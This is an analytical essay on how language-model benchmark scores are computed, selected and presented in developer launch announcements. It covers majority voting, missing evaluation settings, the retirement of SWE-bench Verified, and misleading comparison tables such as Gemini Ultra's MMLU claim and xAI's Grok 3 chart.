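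Majority vote, which some reports call cons@k, also uses k attempts but grades only the answer that comes up most often. For a question with two possible answers, an odd k and a probability p that any one attempt is correct, the chance that the vote is correct is

Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1−p)^(k−i), summed over i from (k+1)/2 to k.

With five attempts the results are:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Majority vote of 5 is correct | At least one of 5 is correct |
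|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |

Voting picks the answer the model gives most often, so it helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on questions where one particular mistake is more common than the correct answer. If the mistakes are scattered across many different answers, the correct one can win with well under half of the votes. This is common in mathematics, where there are many ways to get a number wrong. In the first version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 71.0% to 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 answers.

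Neither pass@k nor a majority-vote score is comparable with the score for a single attempt. Pass@k gives credit for a correct answer even if nobody could have picked it out. Pass@5 is realistic for a programmer who can run automatic tests on five programs and keep the one that works, but not for a patient with five different answers to a medical question. A majority vote does produce one answer, but it takes k times as much computation and works only if answers can match exactly, which rules out essays. The label pass@1 is also a little misleading, because evaluators often calculate it as the average over several attempts.

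Some agent tests let a model submit several answers within one attempt, which has a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions and counted a task as solved if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without feedback. Even the smaller gain comes partly from counting any correct submission. When the researchers graded only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, because models sometimes reached a correct answer and then abandoned it.

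### From answers to a score

A grading program first has to find the final answer in the model's text. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same saved set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers, and the highest and lowest scores differed by nearly 36 points. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.4%. Accepting only a number after a special marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

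On multiple-choice tests, evaluators can skip extraction and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. This works only if the letter is what the model would write next. In Verma's test on MMLU, one model scored 77.2% when it wrote out its answers, but 21.1%, slightly worse than guessing, when the program read the letter probabilities in the wrong place. The same mismatch lowered a Llama model's score by 12.6 points and a Mistral model's by 1.6, so no standard adjustment would correct such scores.

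The grader then decides whether the answer is right. Programming benchmarks run tests on the code, while benchmarks with free-text answers often use a second language model as the judge. Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can have a sizable effect, but gives no measurement. Scores also depend on how the grader treats partly correct answers. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, describes several strict rules. On GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long documents, an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion, so an answer that meets nine out of ten scores zero instead of the 90% it would get with partial credit.

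The last step is to average the results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers who test agents run each task once. They collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Averaging several runs reduces this variation. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times and some other tests once.

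An average also depends on which tasks and runs it includes. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because it had trouble running the rest. If a model solves 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from about 67% to 71%. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across effort settings and hosting companies. That suits an index meant to show the upper end of what a model can do, but the result is usually higher than the average of the same runs.

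### The Evaluation Cards study

*Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) is the largest attempt so far to count how often published results omit such settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues published it with a public website that collects results from leaderboards, model cards, papers and company announcements.

The research team reviewed 52 papers, chosen from 748 candidates and published between 2020 and 2025, that proposed ways to evaluate AI systems or report the results. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations, which the team sorted into five stages: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance and publication. From February to April 2026, the team also interviewed people who run evaluations or use the results in industry, government, academia and civil society. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could rerun a test, and all the policy participants wanted to know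 who had reported the score. The team found the interviewees, most of whom were in North America, through its own contacts.

The paper's interview and result counts differ between the abstract (10 interviews and 101,843 results) and the main text (12 interviews and, as of June 4, 2026, 101,955 results). Both give 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

To judge reproducibility, Reuel and colleagues checked whether each record contained a few basic settings. For an ordinary test these were the temperature and the maximum output length. For a test of agents they added the scaffold, a plan of the evaluation and its limits. A single gap is enough to flag a result, so a record that includes the temperature but not the output length fails in the same way as an empty one. The team applied this check to 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric:

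| Setting | Share of combinations without it, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maximum output length | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan (agent tests only) | 100% |
| Evaluation limits (agent tests only) | 100% |
| At least one required setting | 96.5% |

The check is lenient in one respect, because a result can pass without any information about the prompt, the effort setting or the number of attempts. It is probably too harsh in another, because it covers only what reached the database, and software gathered much of that material automatically. McFadyen and colleagues found four Anthropic documents that referred to time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This seems inconsistent with a figure of 100% for missing limits, unless the database lacks those documents or the software missed the details. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is incomplete. The 96.5% is therefore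 better evidence of what a reader can find in one place than of what evaluators have ever disclosed.

By November 11, 2026, Evaluation Cards had grown to cover 134,652 combinations, of which 78% lacked at least one setting. Output length was missing from 77% and decoding, the way a model picks each next word, from 76%. The share lacking a setting was nearly 20 points lower than five months earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the site now uses different names for the settings it checks, may define them differently, and covers a different mix of results.

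In November, 92% of these results came from third parties and 8%, or roughly 10,800, came from developers. The overall figures therefore mainly describe leaderboards and other outside testers. For a fairer comparison, Reuel and colleagues took 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. The outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' records contained none.

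Missing settings matter most when two scores disagree. In June the database had 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same model on the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. In the most striking case, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the research organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Settings may not be the only cause. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. The software that matches records also identified the benchmark correctly in only 77.4% of a sample that the team checked by hand.

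These disagreements do not show that developers inflate their scores. Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. However, it checked only one model per developer, and its own results had a standard error of 2–3%, so it could easily have missed a gap of less than about 4 points. GPQA Diamond is also a simple test that needs no scaffold, so agreement on it is weak evidence that developers' scores for agents would match independent runs too.

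### Why developers leave settings out

The appendix to McFadyen and colleagues' study lists about 60 published sources of results on seven benchmarks and notes which of six limits each one disclosed. Of the 32 entries from model developers' own announcements and cards, 29 gave no token limit and 24 did not give the number of attempts per task. Of the 28 other entries, which include benchmark papers, leaderboards and outside testers, 13 gave no token limit and 10 did not give the number of attempts.

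Developers seldom explain such gaps, and secrecy seems an unlikely reason for them. OpenAI's reasons for withholding details of GPT-4's design hardly apply to a token limit. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.6 gave the time limit and number of tries for Terminal-Bench 2.0 but none of the six limits for SWE-Bench Pro, and a company that considered such details sensitive would be unlikely to publish them for one coding benchmark and withhold them for another.

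Lack of space is a better reason for omitting settings from a launch announcement than from a long system card, but even a short document has room for the basics. Artificial Analysis fits the number of tasks, the number of repeats, the scoring rule and the use of tools into one table row per benchmark.

Readers often can't infer the settings from a benchmark's name, because many benchmarks have no standard settings. The four libraries for GPQA Diamond use different prompts and temperatures, and evaluators on SWE-Bench Pro have allowed from 50 to 250 turns, each turn being one step in which the agent acts and sees the result. Scores can differ even when a developer follows a published standard. Anthropic used Terminal-Bench's recommended resources, but its scores did not match the official leaderboard because its system stopped any program that exceeded the recommended amount even briefly,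 while the leaderboard's system allowed short bursts.

Evaluators sometimes do not know a setting themselves. Epoch AI notes that some agent tools fix or adjust the effort level in ways the user cannot see or correct. Anthropic learned how much memory mattered only when it investigated the mismatch with the leaderboard. Not knowing is a good excuse for not reporting a few settings, but an evaluator who imposes a token limit or runs a task five times must know the limit and the number of runs.

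Nobody can tell in advance which settings can safely be left out of a report. The same increase in token budget added 0.3 points on HealthBench and nearly 12 on Humanity's Last Exam. For each benchmark, most developers did not report the budget.

The burden of paperwork is a more convincing reason. Reuel and colleagues argue that few developers have adopted forms and checklists, which repeat work developers have already done for their model and system cards. Their own system therefore gathers information automatically, but it can find only what someone has published.

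A guide for journalists on the Evaluation Cards website describes an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". That goes too far, since a gap in the database may come from faulty collection, ignorance or habit. The guide's practical advice is sounder. It tells journalists to write that no result was reported and not to treat a blank as a failure.

Rules set by a benchmark's organisers may be more effective than appeals at getting developers to report their settings. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard requires five tries per task and does not allow entrants to change the time limits. Of the seven developer entries for Terminal-Bench 2.0 in McFadyen and colleagues' list, four included both the number of tries and the time limit. Of the 14 for SWE-Bench Pro, one included the number of tries and none included a time limit. All four Terminal-Bench entries that included both settings came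 from Anthropic, so the difference may be due as much to one company's habits as to the leaderboard's rules.

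## Which benchmarks an announcement shows

A developer also runs many tests on a new model and chooses which results to put in the launch announcement, where it groups them under headings that name an ability, such as coding or reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, has 40 rows of results under nine headings. OpenAI gives a competitor's score in 27 rows, and a competitor did better than Astra in five of them, so the company did publish some unfavorable results. But outsiders rarely know how many other tests a developer ran. *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for a lightweight daily test of language models, points out that developers can publish their models' strong results and withhold weaker ones.

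### Benchmarks in the announcements of 2025

Baack and colleagues read the main announcement for each of the 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They chose the developers, seven American or European and four Chinese, from the leaders of a public ranking site and from the notable models in Stanford's *AI Index*. According to the page for their dataset, *Benchmarking-Cultures-25*, they counted a benchmark only if a main table or chart named it and gave a score. They treated variants such as "HumanEval" and "HumanEval Pass@1" as one benchmark. The announcements for 27 models had no benchmarks, and those for the other 112 had 231 different ones in total.

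The team then sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories, such as mathematics, coding and translation, based on how each benchmark's creators described it. This gave them a fixed standard for comparing the developers' own headings. To check the statistics, team members rewrote each other's analysis programs using only the original data.

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) each appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, the tenth most common in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

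Some developers release many more models than others, so a simple count would favour the tests that those developers like. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked benchmarks by √(developers × releases). A benchmark that four developers showed in nine releases scores √(4 × 9) = 6, while one that a single developer showed in 16 releases scores only 4. The rankings differ greatly between groups of developers:

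| Benchmark | Subject | All | Western | Chinese | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

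A customer choosing between a closed American model and an open Chinese one may therefore find few tests that both developers report.

The 63.2% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it is a share of benchmarks, not of published scores. Almost three-quarters of announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge, so many pairs of announcements report the same test. The dataset also includes tests of speech translation, image editing and Chinese reading comprehension, and the developer of an image editor has no reason to report a mathematics score.

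A popular benchmark can still be flawed. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that benchmark's appearances in the year's announcements came after this report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects benchmarks that at least two of five recent release reports cite, to exclude one-off choices. This is a reasonable way to find influential benchmarks, but their questions still need to be checked.

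Baack and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They covered one year, so they could not measure long-term trends. They left out model cards, where a developer may report tests missing from the announcement. One team member assigned all the categories, though the others reviewed them. The study also could not count tests that developers ran but did not publish. It provides strong evidence that developers choose and describe benchmarks inconsistently. Its conclusion that benchmarks now serve as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing is more of an interpretation, since habit or poor coordination between teams could produce much of the same pattern.

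### Different labels for the same test

LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that showed it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also listed it under agentic abilities. xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases, and Alibaba's labels included "post-training", a stage of development rather than an ability. Some of the remaining 46.3% may have given no label, because the dataset leaves the label blank when an announcement names no ability.

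Relabeling a benchmark can change what readers conclude from the same score. Calling LiveCodeBench a "reasoning" benchmark isn't false, since programming problems require reasoning. But a customer who wants help with legal arguments could easily take a high score under that heading as evidence that the model will be good at them.

Broad labels can also make a table look more varied than it is. Mathematics appears in ten of the study's 15 most popular benchmarks, including all six that the team classed as tests of reasoning and knowledge. It makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA Diamond is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. A model that is strong in mathematics and physics could therefore do well under several headings without being much better at history or law.

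### Benchmarks that developers wrote themselves

In 36 of the 231 cases, a developer reported its model's score on a benchmark that it had created in whole or in part. OpenAI showed ten of its own benchmarks. Overall, 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%.

Of the 36 developer-made benchmarks, 19 (53%) date from 2025, compared with 28% of all the benchmarks in the study. Baack and colleagues see this as a growing trend. They may be right, but announcements from a single year are weak evidence, because developers may always have preferred their own newest tests.

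A developer that writes its own test decides what counts as a good answer, and it can develop the model and the test together. It may favour its own model without meaning to, for instance by choosing tasks that resemble those used in training. Outsiders can look for such problems if the developer publishes the tasks. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI describes at least nine of the 40 rows as internal tests, which outsiders cannot run. Five of the nine include no competitor's score, and Astra came first in the other four.

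Developers can also influence a benchmark without writing it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI advertised its o3 model in December 2024 with a score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the release. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, but readers of the first FrontierMath scores had good reason to want to know about the funding.

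Developers also have good reasons to write their own tests. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, argue that a test used by one company is not necessarily bad, since companies often introduce tests because existing ones miss abilities or risks they care about. Private tasks are also less likely to end up in training data. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but a model may have read about older flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built an internal version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The drop may mean that both models had an unfair advantage on the older flaws, or only that the newer ones are harder to exploit. Outsiders cannot find out which, because the new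 test is private.

### How SWE-bench Verified left the tables

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and has to write a fix. A program then runs tests the model has not seen, some to check that the fix works and others to check that nothing else broke. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company created the set in August 2024 by asking software engineers to review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and remove the faulty ones.

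It spread quickly. Baack and colleagues rank it seventh among all benchmarks in 2025 and fourth for closed models. They call it by far the most widely adopted benchmark published in 2025, though OpenAI says it came out in 2024. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (February 19, 2026), Willison described SWE-bench as one of the benchmarks "the labs love to list" in their releases.

Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and to find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention. For example, one task's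 tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features, as in a task that described one problem but had tests covering three.

OpenAI also argued that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI did not say how many tasks this applied to for each model, so the post does not show how much the problem raised scores.

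The audit identified about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But *SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for software design, reports that the top score had reached 97% by September 2026. A model with that score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82. It may remember the answers or guess what the tests require, and in either case the score overstates its skill at repairing software. Or many of these tasks may have been less faulty than OpenAI thought.

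OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. There is little sign that this choice favoured its own models. In a June table from R&D World (2026), its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on the benchmark, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%.

OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The estimates differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some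 models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Several benchmarks now share the place that SWE-bench Verified once had. *SLR-Eval* includes a survey of the announcements, model cards and system cards for 39 models that six developers released between October 2025 and October 2026:

| Public coding benchmark | Releases (of 39) | Developers (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 6 |
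| SWE-bench Pro | 20 | 6 |
| DeepSWE | 18 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 14 | 3 |
| FrontierCode | 9 | 3 |
| ProgramBench | 9 | 3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3 | 1 |

The survey found 26 public coding benchmarks, 14 of which were each used by only one developer. Benchmark choice therefore remained fragmented into 2026, even within a single subject and with model cards included. The R&D World table still includes SWE-bench Verified scores for four Anthropic models, from 88.6% to 95.5%, but lists "NA" for GPT-5.5.

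### Comparing models after a change of test

That "NA" is the simplest case of a change of test preventing a comparison. From February 2026, anyone using SWE-bench Verified to follow progress at both companies had no new scores from OpenAI.

Comparing OpenAI's own models over time is also difficult. R&D World lists GPT-5.5's coding scores on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Astra announcement, published about three months later, reports neither benchmark. Its coding table includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1 and FrontierCode 1.1, but no version of SWE-bench. There is still some overlap outside coding. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds information on the web, GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% and Astra 91.5%.

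A benchmark can change a lot between versions while keeping its name. Claude Fable 5 scores 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the R&D World table and 44.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's table. A reader who missed the version numbers might think the model had become much worse. The survey's count of 34 releases with Terminal-Bench scores combines all versions, so many of those scores are not comparable.

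Points on different tests are not equivalent. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, the score rose by 6.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 11.1 on SWE-bench Pro. When an old model and a new one were scored on different tests, a reader cannot link them through a third model scored on both, because adding a gain on one test to a gain on the other does not give a meaningful total.

Developers can reduce this problem by running the previous model on the new tests. OpenAI's Astra announcement gives scores for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 38 of its 40 rows. Customers who use an older model still have to look elsewhere for a comparison. Smaller developers face a related problem. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian models do best on MMLU and MATH-500, for which the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus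 5 report no scores.

### How selection can create a lead

Suppose the developers of two equally good models run the same 20 tests. Each test has 200 tasks, and each model has a 50% chance of solving any task. Chance alone will make the scores differ. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for one score and about 5 points for the difference between the two models' scores on the same test.

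Over all 20 tests, A's average lead should be close to zero. Suppose A's developer publishes only the five tests where A's lead is largest. In 20 independent draws from a normal distribution, the five largest are on average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard errors above the mean. At 5 points per standard error, A would lead on the published tests by about 9.3, 7.0, 5.7, 4.6 and 3.7 points.

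| Rows published | Average apparent lead for A |
|---|---|
| Best 1 of 20 | 9.3 points |
| Best 5 of 20 | 6.1 points |
| Best 10 of 20 | 3.8 points |
| All 20 | 0 points |

A's developer can publish a table in which A wins all five rows if A wins at least five of the 20 tests, and the chance of that is 99.4%, ignoring ties. If the developer had chosen the five tests before seeing any results, the chance of A winning all five would be only about 3% (0.5^5). B's developer can also choose tests after seeing the results, so in almost 99% of cases both companies could publish five rows of true scores in which their own model wins every row.

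A developer can add to the effect by also choosing among versions of its model. If it tests two equally good versions and reports the better score in each row, it gains about 2 points per row before choosing which rows to show. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind Llama 4 "used different models for different benchmarks".

Larger tests reduce this false lead. With 2,000 tasks per test instead of 200, the average lead in the best five rows falls from 6.1 points to 1.9. Repeating the five tests would remove the lead, since A would have no advantage the second time. But real models have different strengths and weaknesses. If A is actually better at five of the tests and worse at others, an independent tester who repeats those five will confirm every score, and the table will still misrepresent A's overall ability.

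The example also shows roughly how large a lead benchmark selection can explain. Astra led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points on DeepSWE v1.1, which chance could easily produce on a single test. It led GPT-5.6 Sol by 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, more than twice the largest lead in the example. Benchmark selection is very unlikely to produce a lead that large between equally good models.

### Good reasons to change tests

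The most common honest reason for leaving out a benchmark is saturation, when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.5% and 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. With 500 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points, so the half-point gap is too small to show which model is better. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses benchmark records to study how often leading developers advance, ignores results on three older tests, MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, after the date of the last record on each. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so its successors have almost no room to improve on those tests.

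Models also gain abilities that older benchmarks do not cover. Baack and colleagues classed 12 benchmarks as tests of strategic planning, which means working out and carrying out the steps towards a goal. All 12 dated from 2025, so a developer that wanted to report on this ability had no older test in the dataset to use. Even the newest tables have gaps. Of the 26 coding benchmarks in the *SLR-Eval* survey, 24 give the model a fixed description of what to build and check only whether the code matches it. None checks whether the description itself is sensible, though judging that is a large part of a software designer's job.

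Besides saturation, a developer may leave out a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons, according to the study of Indian models, and a blank in a table looks the same in every case. Readers can be more confident that a change of test is honest when the developer explains it publicly, as OpenAI did for both versions of SWE-bench, or reports the old and new tests together for a time. Anthropic reported scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so readers can follow its models from one test to the other.

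## How rival models are chosen and scored in comparison tables

A launch table usually has a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. After choosing the benchmarks, the developer chooses which rival models to include, and which version and effort setting to use for each. To get a rival's score, it can test the model itself, copy the score the rival published, or take one from an outside leaderboard. A single table may mix all three. Where the developer has no score to show, it usually prints a dash.

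R&D World, a trade publication that sells no model, copied every figure in its June 2026 table from the developers, using Anthropic's system cards for Claude and OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 has 84.3% and GPT-5.5 has 83.4% "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own scaffold. The 0.9-point gap may come from the models, the scaffolds or both. On BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.8 has two scores, 84.3% for a single agent and 88.5% for several agents working together, while GPT-5.5 has only one, 84.4%. GPT-5.5 is therefore 0.1 points ahead of Opus 4.8's single-agent score and 4.1 points behind its multi-agent score.

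### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with a score of 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. Google called Gemini Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the test. The usual estimate of the experts' score was 89.8%.

OpenAI had measured GPT-4's 86.4% with five worked examples in the prompt and one answer per question. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question, and a program then chose one answer. Google labelled the scores "5-shot" and "CoT@32" in its launch table (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning), so a careful reader could tell that the methods differed, but not how much this affected the scores.

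The comparisons that readers needed were in Google's technical report. Google's researchers had run GPT-4 themselves through OpenAI's paid interface in November 2023, and they reported results for both models under several methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Most probable answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 points |
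| Written reasoning, majority vote of 32 | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 points |
| Written reasoning, vote of 32 with a confidence threshold | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points |

GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini Ultra under three of the four methods. Google's headline compared Gemini Ultra's score from the last row with GPT-4's from the first, which gave Gemini Ultra a lead of 3.6 points.

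The method in the last row was Google's own. The model first wrote 32 answers to each question, with reasoning. If a large enough share of them agreed, the program accepted the majority's answer. Otherwise, it used the answer that the model rated most probable without writing out any reasoning. The researchers set the required share separately for each model, using questions outside the test. Compared with a plain majority vote, the threshold raised Gemini Ultra's score by 5 points and left GPT-4's unchanged.

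Google could fairly say that Gemini Ultra won by 90.0% to 87.3% when each model used its best method. It had also tested GPT-4 with the same procedure and a threshold of its own. But Google's researchers developed this procedure while working on Gemini, and nobody had spent comparable effort looking for one that suited GPT-4. The first two rows were a better guide to ordinary use, because someone who asked a chatbot a question got one answer, not the result of 32. Gemini Ultra beat human experts only in the last row.

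### Claude 3 and an old version of GPT-4

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, its comparison table listed Gemini Ultra's MMLU score as 83.7% instead of the better-known 90.0%. That score and the 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model, were both obtained with five examples. Methods varied elsewhere in the table. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Opus scored 95.0% with no examples, GPT-4 scored 92.0% with five, and Gemini Ultra scored 94.4% with a majority vote of 32. Anthropic printed the method in each cell, and any advantage from the different methods in the GSM8K row probably went to the rival models.

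The larger problem was the GPT-4 column. Anthropic had copied the scores that OpenAI published in March 2023 for the first public version of GPT-4. By the time Claude 3 came out, OpenAI was offering newer versions called GPT-4 Turbo. Chan lists these four results from the launch:

| Benchmark | Subject | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 86.8% | 86.4% |
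| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 50.45% | 35.7% |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 84.9% | 67% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 60.1% | 52.9% |

Anthropic added a footnote saying that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that they had tested GPT-4 Turbo, without the elaborate prompts that had seemed likely to explain the higher scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that both models were tested on, and was competitive on the rest. The Microsoft team had not run GPQA, where Opus was slightly ahead.

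Many readers wrongly took Anthropic's table to mean that Opus was much better than the version of GPT-4 then available. Chan, who had used all the models, thought Claude 3 was slightly better than any available version of GPT-4, so the table ranked the models about correctly but overstated the lead. Chan also thought it reasonable for Anthropic to use OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI often updated its models without announcing new benchmark scores, so competitors had to use old scores or run the benchmarks themselves. Anthropic could easily have prevented most of the confusion by adding "March 2023" to the GPT-4 column heading.

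When OpenAI launched GPT-4o two months later, its comparison had a different fault. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's MMLU score of 88.7%, measured with written reasoning, with scores that other models had achieved without it. Under the method used for the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption said how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, but as Chan points out, it did not make clear that the other models had been tested differently.

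### The missing vote in xAI's Grok 3 chart

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 with a bar chart of results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The bars for its two reasoning models had a solid part for the score on a single attempt and a lighter part above it for a majority vote over 64 answers. Grok 3 reached 93.3% with the majority vote. xAI left out a majority-vote score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, so that model's bar had no lighter part.

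The technology site TechCrunch reported at the time that both Grok models scored lower than o3-mini-high on single attempts. The order of the bars depended on comparing a vote across multiple attempts with a single attempt, as Google's headline comparison had done 14 months earlier. Voting can easily change scores by that much on this kind of test, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the previous year's competition.

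An OpenAI employee accused xAI of misleading the public. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts in the past. OpenAI had used lighter bar sections to show majority-vote scores, for example when it introduced o1 in September 2024. But that chart compared only OpenAI's own models and gave a vote score for each. Babuschkin's complaint about OpenAI may have been fair, but it did not explain why xAI's chart had no vote score for o3-mini-high.

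xAI had a better defence. The 2025 competition took place in February, days after OpenAI released o3-mini, so OpenAI's announcement could not have included a vote score for xAI to copy. xAI would have had to produce one itself. The competition has 30 problems across its two papers, so a vote over 64 answers per problem needs at most 30 × 64 = 1,920 answers, a trivial expense for a company that had just trained one of the world's largest models. Alternatively, xAI could have left the lighter parts off its own bars.

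### The Claude Fable 5.2 table

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with a table of 14 benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) lists the four comparison models: Anthropic's own Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) also counts 14 benchmarks, while *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) counts 15 lines of scores because one benchmark, AA-Briefcase, has two scoring methods. One of the two new models led on 13 of the 15.

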